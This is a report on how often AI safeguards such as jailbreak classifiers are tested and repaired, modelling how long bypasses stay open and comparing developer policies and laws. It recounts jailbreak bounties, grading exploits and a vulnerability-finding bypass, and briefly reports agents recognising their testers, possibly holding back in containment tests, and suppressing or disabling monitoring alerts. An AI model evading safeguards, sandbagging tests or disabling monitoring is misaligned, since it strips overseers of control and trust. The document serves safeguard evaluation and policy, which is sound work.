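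For the estimate to be usable, a developer would have to give both teams the same unchanged version and keep their findings separate until both had finished. Finding enough teams need not be difficult. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, lists at least five outside testers for one developer. The developer would also need to decide in advance what counts as the same bypass. Counting two role-play attacks with different characters as one bypass, for example, increases the overlap between the teams' findings and therefore the apparent coverage.

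The estimate gives every bypass equal weight, whereas proof test coverage weights faults by how often they occur. If users are five times as likely to discover each of the 16 known bypasses as each of the remaining four, the teams' weighted coverage is 95 per cent. That weighting suits casual users but would be too optimistic for experts who look for what others have missed.

### Other reasons why tests miss bypasses

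The tested system may differ from the one in service. One report in Anthropic's first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers. An implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error. Cunningham and colleagues also found bugs in the surrounding software that worked as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the system end to end.

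A test may also cover only some kinds of misuse. Davies points out that company documents can make a model look robust while people on social media post harmful answers from it soon after release. The documents and the posts can both be accurate, because developers concentrate their strongest safeguards on a narrow set of requests, such as those about biological weapons.

Short tests miss bypasses that take a long time to develop. The developer in the Future of Life Institute's list gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access before release. The only universal jailbreak found in the bounty for Anthropic's single-classifier system took 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. The results of automated red teaming may depend just as much on the computing budget. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes tests of AI agents in which raising the limit on computing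 power changed the measured capability.

Better access can make up for some of the missing time. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave AISI's researchers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models, according to CyberScoop, a computer security trade publication. A tester with an ordinary account sees only a refusal and has to guess which safeguard caused it. With access to the separate parts, the tester can work on one at a time. A team with this access is likely to find more of the flaws, but the time it needs understates how long real attackers would take, because they lack this help.

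Rewards influence what people look for. In Anthropic's first bounty, participants qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve a bypass further. Many of the best-scoring reports came from participants who exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Some rephrased a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

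The definition of success can also hide findings. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Such gaps matter because someone who needs help with only one step of a project doesn't need a universal jailbreak. The nine reports with answers to more than six of the ten questions support Willison's view, although Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

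A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it refuses more often than in ordinary use, the safeguard will look stronger than it is. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that, despite initial countermeasures, an open-source agent called OpenClaw running in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. This shows that an agent can recognise its testers, but not how often recognition changes the outcome of a safeguard test. Testers can reduce the clues by sending test requests through ordinary accounts and mixing them with harmless requests.

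### What the UK AI Security Institute asks of a test

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, preferably including the kinds of attacker and any assumptions. A developer that wants to stop novices from completing a long weapons project may reasonably focus on universal jailbreaks, but readers can judge that choice only if the developer has explained it.

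The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some prevent users from getting harmful help from the system, some keep certain people from using it at all, and some maintain the other safeguards over time. A red team exercise that attacks only the classifiers tests one part of this list, and does not show whether the developer would notice and ban an account after hundreds of blocked requests.

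The next step is to collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from red teaming single safeguards or all of them together, from fixed sets of attacks, and from automated tests. The institute considers it important for third parties to run tests or assess the developer's own results. A developer with two outside teams could include the overlap between their findings in this evidence.

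New jailbreaks can make a good result obsolete, so the developer also needs a plan to reassess the safeguards regularly. It must then decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet their requirements and will continue to do so. The institute recommends sharing this justification with relevant third parties for criticism and suggests publishing a version with sensitive details removed. If that version included the hours of testing, the testers' access and the exact system tested, outside readers could judge how much the test probably missed.

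## Setting a revalidation schedule for an AI safeguard

A developer that plans to reassess a safeguard regularly has to decide what triggers each test. It can test on fixed dates, as plants do with shutdown valves, or after an event that might have weakened the safeguard, such as a new model version. Or it can have people search for bypasses continuously.

### Fixed dates, events and continuous testing

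Fixed dates are the easiest to plan and to check. A reviewer can see whether the developer skipped a test, and outside teams can book their time in advance. But if somebody posts a universal jailbreak a week after a six-monthly exercise, it may work for almost six months unless someone reports it. The developer will probably also have changed the model or its classifiers since the last exercise, so the result applies to a system that is no longer in service.

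Tests triggered by events deal with the changes a developer knows about. Different events call for different tests.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model may understand disguised requests that the old one didn't, and give more useful answers | Full red team exercise and a new estimate of the possible harm |
| New or retuned classifier | Which requests it blocks; old bypasses may work again | Known attacks first, then a red team that adapts |
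| New tool, such as web browsing | The routes by which harmful text can enter or leave | Whether the classifiers run on every new route, and attacks that use the tool |
| New class of attack | What outsiders know | The new attack and variants of it, on the unchanged safeguard |
| Capability jump | The harm that each bypass can do | Whether the safeguard is still strong enough for the risk |

A retuned classifier needs a new test, even if the developer changed it only to inconvenience fewer users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced "fallbacks" by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. In a fallback, the system hands a biology question to a less capable model. Fable 5 now answers many questions that the earlier safeguards diverted, so red team results from before the update don't carry over.

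The weakness of this schedule is that some events go unnoticed. A user who finds a bypass may tell nobody, and a setting can switch off a classifier without leaving a record, as happened on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Developers disclose little about how often they update deployed models, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, so outside evaluators may not know that there is a new version to test. A developer that updates its classifiers every day can't run a full exercise after each update, so it has to set a threshold for testing. Many small changes can then add up to a large one without triggering a test.

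Continuous testing avoids long gaps between tests. Clymer and colleagues prefer it because a developer that tests periodically has to extrapolate from one result to the next, which is hard to do reliably. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, is a standing offer to pay for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems. It also tests whether the company's monitoring detects them, and gives people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

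A continuous search can still miss flaws in the safeguard. The searchers may all lack the same technique or never use the route on which a classifier is off. They can also get bored, and Clymer and colleagues suggest replacing contractors who perform much worse than the rest. After some months, the searchers will already have answered all the test questions, so unlike a real user, they will know what a correct answer looks like.

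Since these schedules miss different things, a developer can combine them. A daily automatic check would show whether each classifier is running on each route. A permanent red team or bounty participants would look for new bypasses, and each event in the table would trigger its own test. A full exercise on a fixed date, run by people new to the system, would catch some of what the other checks missed.

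### How much of the time some bypass is open

The following example is invented, because nobody has published a rate at which outsiders discover bypasses of a commercial model's safeguards. Suppose they discover bypasses at random, four times a year on average, and every test finds all of them. The developer then takes time r to close the bypasses the test found.

To find how often the safeguard has at least one open bypass, pick a random moment and look back to the latest test whose repairs are finished. That test took place between r and r + τ ago. The safeguard has no open bypass only if nobody has discovered one since then. For a period of length s, the probability of no discovery is exp(−λs). Averaging over all periods from r to r + τ gives:

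share of time with an open bypass = 1 − exp(−λr) × (1 − exp(−λτ)) / (λτ)

If tests run every six months, λτ is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If repairs take half a month, λr is 4 × 1/24 = 0.167. The share is then 1 − 0.846 × 0.432, or 63 per cent.

| Test interval | Repair time | Average number of open bypasses | Share of time with at least one open | Longest time one can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Half a month | 1.17 | 63% | 6½ months |
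| 1 month | Half a month | 0.33 | 28% | 1½ months |
| 1 week | Half a month | 0.21 | 19% | 22 days |
| 1 month | 1 day | 0.18 | 16% | 1 month and a day |
| 1 week | 1 day | 0.05 | 5% | 8 days |

The valve formula λτ/2 does not work here. For six-monthly tests it gives 1, whereas the correct figure with instant repairs is 57 per cent. Adding λr for repairs raises the result to 1.17, which is the average number of open bypasses (the third column), not a share of time. If two bypasses are open in the same week, the formula counts that week twice, although one is enough to leave the safeguard open. For Green and Bell's valve, λτ was 0.014, so overlaps hardly ever occurred. They are also rare here with weekly tests and one-day repairs, so the two columns agree.

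Faster repairs can reduce the time a safeguard is open to bypass more than extra tests can. Monthly tests with one-day repairs leave it open for less time than weekly tests with half-month repairs. If repairs take half a month, even daily tests can't bring the share of time it is open below about 15 per cent, because each bypass still works until the developer fixes it.

The result also depends heavily on how often outsiders find a bypass, and the figure of once every three months is invented. If they found one every month, weekly tests with one-day repairs would leave the safeguard open 14 per cent of the time.

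The assumption that every test finds every bypass is the most optimistic one. Suppose a fifth of the bypasses use techniques that the red team never tries, and they stay open until the developer replaces the safeguard at the end of each year. They arrive at a rate of 0.8 a year, and on their own they leave the safeguard open for:

1 − (1 − exp(−0.8)) / 0.8 = 31 per cent of the time

With weekly tests and one-day repairs for the other bypasses, the total is 34 per cent instead of 5. Testing every day would hardly change the total. Replacing the safeguard every three months would reduce the contribution of the missed bypasses to 9 per cent, if the replacement closed them all and introduced no new flaws. As with valves, random misses matter much less. If the red team missed a random fifth of the bypasses each time, the total would be about 7 per cent.

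### From hours of evasion to an estimate of risk

An open bypass causes harm only if somebody uses it for long enough. Clymer and colleagues connect bypasses to harm in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that the risk an AI assistant adds by helping novices cause one kind of large-scale harm is below a set limit.

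The developer first asks experts for a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of such a project. Members of a red team then try to get the safeguarded model to answer them. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards. A curve for each member shows how the number of requests answered grows with the hours spent evading safeguards. If a member finds a universal jailbreak, their curve stays low for a long time and then rises steeply, because each further request takes almost no time.

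Some safeguards, such as account bans, would distort the curve, so the developer tests them separately. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, the team would spend its time opening new ones. In the main test, the developer therefore only tells members when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. To find out how much time to add, a different team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

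Daily repairs cause the opposite problem. A red team member with a jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, but the experts judged that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. The developer therefore runs its repair process after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

An uplift model converts the curves into risk. It assumes that the safeguards only cost users time. Someone who can use Q answers a day needs r/Q days to work through r requests on an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, the same person reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days. The expected damage per year is then:

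risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this for the protected assistant and for a world without it. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 people a year start such a project. With an unprotected model, the project takes 60 requests over 30 days, and anyone who persists that long has a 10 per cent chance of success. Half of the 20 persist, so one attempt a year succeeds on average. If the safeguards add 90 days, perhaps only one person in 20 would persist for the full 120 days, and the average would fall to 0.1 successes a year. A universal jailbreak that reduced the added 90 days to almost nothing would bring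 the average back to about one, even if the model and the people had not changed.

Three policies follow from the model. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, it keeps testing, and the red team may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real user could. If the risk is predicted to exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this continuous estimate as a way to keep up with new evasion methods and a growing number of people trying them.

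### Why a month is enough in the simulation

To check the one-month limit, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. Novices start projects at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak removes all protection. The novices then continue from where they were, progressing as fast as they would with an unprotected model. They ran the simulation many times and added up the risk.

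After the jailbreak appeared, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because even unhindered users need time to finish the projects. A developer with a one-month limit could therefore restrict access in time, even if it found no way to repair the safeguards.

However, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the one-month limit begins when the developer identifies the growing risk. With these numbers, the developer has two months to detect the jailbreak, so tests can be at most two months apart, provided the test finds it. A developer that relied only on six-monthly tests could take seven months to correct a jailbreak that appeared just after a test, and with quarterly tests it could take four.

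None of these numbers should be used directly in a real schedule. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a developer needs. They describe the uplift model as a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and the three-month figure depends on the example values they chose. If news of the jailbreak attracted more people, a possibility the simulation excludes, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

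The argument fails completely for harms that someone can cause within days. The model includes only projects that take at least two weeks, so the slow rise in risk is partly a result of excluding shorter ones.

### Detection time plus response time

A simple rule follows. Suppose a bypass becomes available to an attacker today. The developer detects it after some time and then needs more time to close it or restrict access. The attacker fails only if the project takes longer than both together:

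detection time + response time < time the attacker needs

The same rule exists in physical and computer security. Schwartau, who writes on computer security, illustrates it with a jewellery store where the alarm and the police response together take 121 seconds. The shop window protects the store only if it withstands hammers for longer than that, because otherwise the robbers can leave before the police arrive.

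With fixed test dates, a bypass that nobody reports and monitoring misses can go undetected for up to one test interval. The table shows what the rule allows.

| Time the attacker needs with a working bypass | Response time | Longest test interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 1 month | Half a month | Half a month |
| 2 weeks | 1 day | 13 days |
| 3 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| 1 hour | 1 day | None is short enough |

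A cautious estimate of the attacker's time should exclude the hours it takes to find a bypass, because somebody else may already have published one, and any work that doesn't need the model. A person who has spent months collecting equipment may need the model's help for only a few days, and can finish quickly once a jailbreak appears. The simulation allows for this by letting people keep their progress. Its three-month result describes the total risk from many projects, so a single attacker who is nearly finished may need far less time.

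A developer should use a measured response time, which covers confirming a reported problem, judging how serious it is, preparing and testing a repair, and installing it wherever the model is available. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising this before release. A drill that begins with a made-up report on a Friday evening would give a more realistic figure than a plan would.

Preparing the repair may take less time than the other steps. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a safeguard can adapt after its developer has seen a single example of an attack. The tests used six attack strategies against three models protected by an input classifier. For each strategy, another language model took one successful jailbreak and wrote up to 1,000 similar ones for different harmful requests, and the researchers trained the classifier on them. The success rate of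 further attacks with the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. For altered versions of the attacks, such as requests in Morse code when the classifier had been trained on other ciphers, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12 per cent when the researchers trained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone and 1.3 per cent when they used the full set of generated ones. But the attacks came from existing software and did not adapt to this defence. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the defence might design attacks to get around it. They also assumed that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the event, and did not measure how long detection or installation would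 take.

A case from June 2026 gives some idea of how long it takes to respond to a safeguard bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In response, on 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

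The suspension lasted 19 days, including talks with the government, so the repair alone may have taken less time. The withdrawal of access took effect almost at once. For a threat that matures within two weeks, withdrawing access would have met the rule in this case, but waiting for the new classifier might not have.

### What frequent testing costs

Shorter intervals also make each test weaker, unless the developer increases the total effort. Suppose skilled testers need 580 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the shortest average consistent with the bounty results for Anthropic's production classifiers. Four people working 40 hours a week would then have only a 24 per cent chance of finding one in any given week, so a clean weekly result would be weak evidence that the safeguard still works. Treating the same work as one continuous search would not speed it up. Halving the average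 detection time would take eight people, and the jailbreak they found might not be the one outsiders were using.

Replaying known attacks every day is much cheaper but cannot find new bypasses. Monitoring can find new bypasses when people use them, if the developer keeps conversations long enough to examine them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 for this reason. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that the policy has real downsides with customers.

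Hasty repairs also hurt users. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* both report that the classifier that blocked the Amazon technique flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A developer that responds to every finding by blocking more will gradually make its model less useful, and will then have to retune the safeguards and test them again. Clymer and colleagues also worry that overcautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden developers without good reason.

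Ranking bypasses by severity helps limit these costs. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others can find it. The last two factors help estimate the attacker's time in the rule because they indicate how soon someone could use the bypass. Assessors can raise the level if a repair is unlikely soon. For the most severe class, Anthropic plans to start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the reporting channels day and night.

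A severity score can also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been dangerous then but would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Putting a more capable model behind the same safeguard can raise the score, so a developer that leaves a minor bypass open should rescore it when upgrading the model.

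### Restricting access when the rule cannot be met

If an attacker needs a bypass for only an hour, no test schedule will find it in time. Peng and colleagues think rapid repairs may also be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. In these cases, the developer has to restrict access before anyone finds a bypass.

The restriction can apply to only some users or uses of a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic also intends to block work such as writing software exploits, which security professionals need to do, until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Verified access reduces the number of people who could exploit a bypass and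 makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't eliminate misuse.

Restriction after a bypass becomes known is more controversial. Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 directive, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal one. It said that if every narrow bypass were a reason to recall a model, developers could hardly release new models. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, which supports the claim that this bypass added little. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the principle is sound because the rule concerns the time an attacker needs to cause harm, and a bypass that offers nothing new doesn't shorten that time.

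This assessment took about two weeks, and somebody had to decide whether to keep the model available in the meantime. A developer can make that decision in advance for each kind of misuse. If serious harm would take months, the developer can leave access open while it investigates. If harm could follow within days, it should suspend the affected capability first and restore it if the bypass turns out to be minor.

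## Checking the retesting duties in developer frameworks and law

A developer can quietly drop a test schedule that it has set only for itself. Published policies and laws make that harder, but most of the duties they impose concern documents. A developer may be required to publish a risk report every six months and review its policy every year, and could do both without anyone attacking its safeguards again. Anyone judging a schedule has to check exactly what the developer must repeat.

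### The texts compared

Three of the texts are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1). The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow the Californian law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

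| Text | What the developer must repeat | Fixed interval | Events that trigger it | Who does it | Time limit for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report, including how well safeguards work | 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model | Anthropic; outside review in some cases | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability tests and a report on safeguards | None | New frontier model; significant change in deployment; signs that safeguards are failing | OpenAI; outside testers if it sees a need | None |
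| Google DeepMind's framework | Review of safeguards and the safety case | None apparent | External release; large internal rollout | Google DeepMind | None apparent |
| EU Code | Review of the developer's framework | 12 months | Doubts about the framework or adherence to it | Developer | None |
| EU Code | Report on each model, with a full risk assessment | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Significant update; doubts about earlier conclusions | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days; none for repairs |
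| California's SB 53 | Review of the developer's framework | 12 months | New or substantially modified model requires a public report | Developer | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; none for repairs |
| New York's RAISE Act | Review of the developer's framework | 12 months | As in California | Developer | Incident reports in 72 hours; none for repairs |

None of these texts appears to set a deadline for retesting a deployed model's safeguards by attacking them, though the EU Code comes closest.

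### The developers' own policies

Anthropic's risk report has to describe the safeguards on each model it covers and discuss their effectiveness. The company could do this with new red team results, or with old results and an argument that they still hold. The report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If reports come out six months apart, the description of safeguards in one report could be up to seven months old when the next appears.

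Between reports, Anthropic relies on red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to assess jailbreaks "continually", but its policy sets no minimum amount of this work. The policy does make one promise that a tester could check: to keep classifiers at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers. A red team would need to attack the old and new versions with equal effort, and make enough attempts to detect a difference in robustness. In the bounties that Cunningham and colleagues compared, the intervals for the earliest and latest systems overlapped.

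Anthropic also aims, by the time its models can automate AI research, for its internal red team to find more potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. A developer could track this by counting how many of the potential jailbreaks reported through the bounty its own team had already found, which would give a rough measure of coverage.

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The audits at Buncefield also checked procedures rather than outcomes, and they missed a switch that could not work. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report's substance only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

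Events, not dates, trigger OpenAI's framework. It applies to new frontier models, to agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and to significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it. Minor updates count only if they make the model unexpectedly more capable. All these events happen inside the company. A different clause applies if someone outside finds a bypass. When there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, OpenAI will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. A jailbreak posted on a public forum would probably lead to such a review, but one that its users keep to themselves would not.

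For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and the level the safeguard has to reach, much as an engineer starts from a target PFDavg. The framework doesn't limit how long a measurement stays valid. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards for later models and to need few new stress tests for most releases. Relying on earlier tests is reasonable for a minor update, but not for a much more capable model, because a safeguard failure could do more harm.

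Google DeepMind bases its decisions on a safety case, which its governance body must approve before a model with dangerous capabilities becomes generally available. Google DeepMind (2025) also promised to keep reviewing and updating the safeguards and the safety case after deployment. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that version 3.0 extended these reviews to large internal rollouts. Readers can check whether a review took place before a launch if the company publishes it, but the promise to keep reviewing sets no deadline.

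### The EU Code and the state laws

The Code requires a developer to assess its framework, the document that describes how it manages risk, every year. The developer checks whether the framework is adequate and whether its staff have followed it. This duty is easy to misread, and BCLP, a law firm, summarizes it as a risk assessment at least every 12 months. A developer that had skipped a promised test would have to confront that in the framework assessment, but the assessment doesn't replace the test.

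A separate part of the Code covers risk assessments of the models themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must carry out the full assessment before releasing a model and before a significant update. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, adds that the developer must also run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life, and repeat the full assessment before updating its report on the model. For its most capable models, a developer must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so this interval applies to them regardless of their own policies.

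One of the exceptions to the six-month duty fits AI safeguards badly. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report. But a newly discovered bypass can weaken a classifier even when the model has not changed. The developer still has to update the report if it has good reason to think its earlier conclusion about the risk no longer holds. This covers bypasses the developer knows about, but not the unknown ones that a scheduled test is meant to find.

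California's law lets a large developer decide how, and how often, to assess whether its safeguards are adequate and to use outside assessors. The developer must describe how it does both in a published framework, which it must follow and review at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This duty applies only to assessments that exist, and it doesn't cover the public product.

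Because the developer must follow its published framework, a missed test date could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that has promised nothing specific avoids this risk, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "regularly" to "every three months". The state may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy, so readers also need to check which document contains it. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian law and the EU Code.

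### Deadlines apply to reports, not repairs

The deadlines of days or hours in the laws and the Code are for reporting incidents to the authorities. In California, reportable incidents include a death after someone steals a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A red team's discovery of a universal jailbreak would not normally count. Even after a reportable incident, the developer can meet the deadline without fixing the flaw.

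An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer to a limit on response time. From October 2024 to February 2026, before releasing a model that needed its stronger protections, the company had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to stop them from meaningfully helping someone cause a catastrophe. This applies the rule that detection and response together must take less time than the attacker needs, but it doesn't specify either time. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that attackers would find it hard to get around its safeguards "reliably, sustainably". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

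### Fixed intervals in computer security

Banks, shops and software suppliers also face people who search for weaknesses, and some of the rules they must follow set test dates. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, applies to organizations that handle card data, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms. In the United States, federal agencies may buy encryption products, called cryptographic modules, only if an accredited laboratory has tested them under a government programme.

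| Scheme | What has to be repeated | Interval | Also required after | If the test finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Automated vulnerability scan | 3 months | Significant change | Fix and scan again |
| PCI DSS | Penetration test, in which skilled testers try to break in | 12 months | Significant change | Fix according to risk and test again |
| DORA | Threat-led test on live systems, for selected firms | 3 years, unless the supervisor changes it | – | Send the supervisor a plan for repairs |
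| US module validation | Laboratory validation of one version | 5 years | Change to the module | The module cannot be validated until the flaw is fixed |

The payment card standard has three features that the AI texts lack. It separates a quick, frequent check for known weaknesses from a slower test by people who adapt their methods. It requires a second test to confirm that a repair worked. It also requires organizations to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of the patch's release.

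PCI DSS gives reasons for some of its intervals. Merchants must test once a year that the network holding card data is properly separated from the rest, but service providers must do so every six months. The stated reasons are that service providers often hold more card data, that a break-in at one can spread to many customers, and that their networks are larger and change more often. In the terms used for valves, each failure does more harm and the failure rate λ is higher. Both points apply at least as strongly to an AI model with millions of users and frequent updates. But the standard contains no calculation for either interval.

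DORA's three-year test is much more thorough. The testers study which criminals or states might attack the firm, then imitate their current methods on its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Most of the firm's staff don't know the test is under way, so it also shows whether they would notice an attack. Firms that use their own testers have to bring in outsiders for every third test. The three-year interval probably reflects the cost and the risk to live systems more than any estimate of how fast defences weaken. Between these tests, firms have to test the systems behind their critical functions by other methods at least once a year.

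US validations, by contrast, expire after five years even if nobody has found anything wrong. The module then moves to a "historical" list, and agencies shouldn't choose it for new systems. Suppliers therefore have to return for testing against current requirements. An AI developer could likewise set an expiry date for red team results, after which someone would have to repeat the test or justify relying on the old result.

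None of these numbers should be copied directly. At the invented rate of four discovered bypasses a year, with half a month for repairs, a yearly test that found every bypass would still leave at least one open about 79 per cent of the time. A company's network also limits who can reach many of its weak points, whereas anyone with an account can attack an AI model's classifiers all day.

### What the record shows

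The clearest case of a missed date concerns capability tests, which Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, required at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) recounts that when the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that the latest round had finished three days late. This trivial delay came to light because the policy set a specific interval. Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, so they could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that neither lapse posed more than minimal risk and extended the interval to six months.

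Other developers have also removed numbers from their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms) more than doubled. The 2025 version has no such figure. Google DeepMind initially aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the second version of its framework replaced this with an intention to test regularly. All these figures were for capability tests, and the developers never had comparable ones for safeguard tests.

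In one case, OpenAI acted before updating its policy. Its 2025 framework has a higher capability level, called Critical, at which safeguards are necessary even during development. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and described its safeguards, but still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it broke no firm promise, but outsiders had no revised framework against which to judge the safeguards. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for safety cases as work in progress.

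It's also unclear who was responsible for the tests. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Safeguards have been tested repeatedly, but the public evidence does not show that developers kept to a schedule. Anthropic ran bounties on successive versions of its classifiers, and government testers examined some of them before and after deployment. The timing of these tests depended on new versions or arrangements with particular testers. No developer appears to have published a dated result showing that it attacked a deployed model's safeguards again because a promised interval had ended. Developers may do this privately, but they could publish the date, version and hours of effort without revealing much to an attacker.

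OpenAI has since announced more testing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company also continuously red-teams the barriers around its training systems by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This is the most frequent safeguard test that any of the three developers has described, but it covers the containment of models during training, not the classifiers that users face. The test also depends on the attacking models making a real effort. A model that recognized the test could hold back, and the result would look the same as effective containment.

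That month OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organizations that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will examine, among other things, how well safeguards work over longer periods. Apollo, for example, will assess whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers. If assessors stay long enough to test the same safeguard twice, they could produce the first independent measurement of how it changes. OpenAI says reports will follow.

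In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent can switch off a safeguard, the safeguard needs a check that runs where the agent can't reach it, and neither a yearly policy review nor a report every six months provides one.

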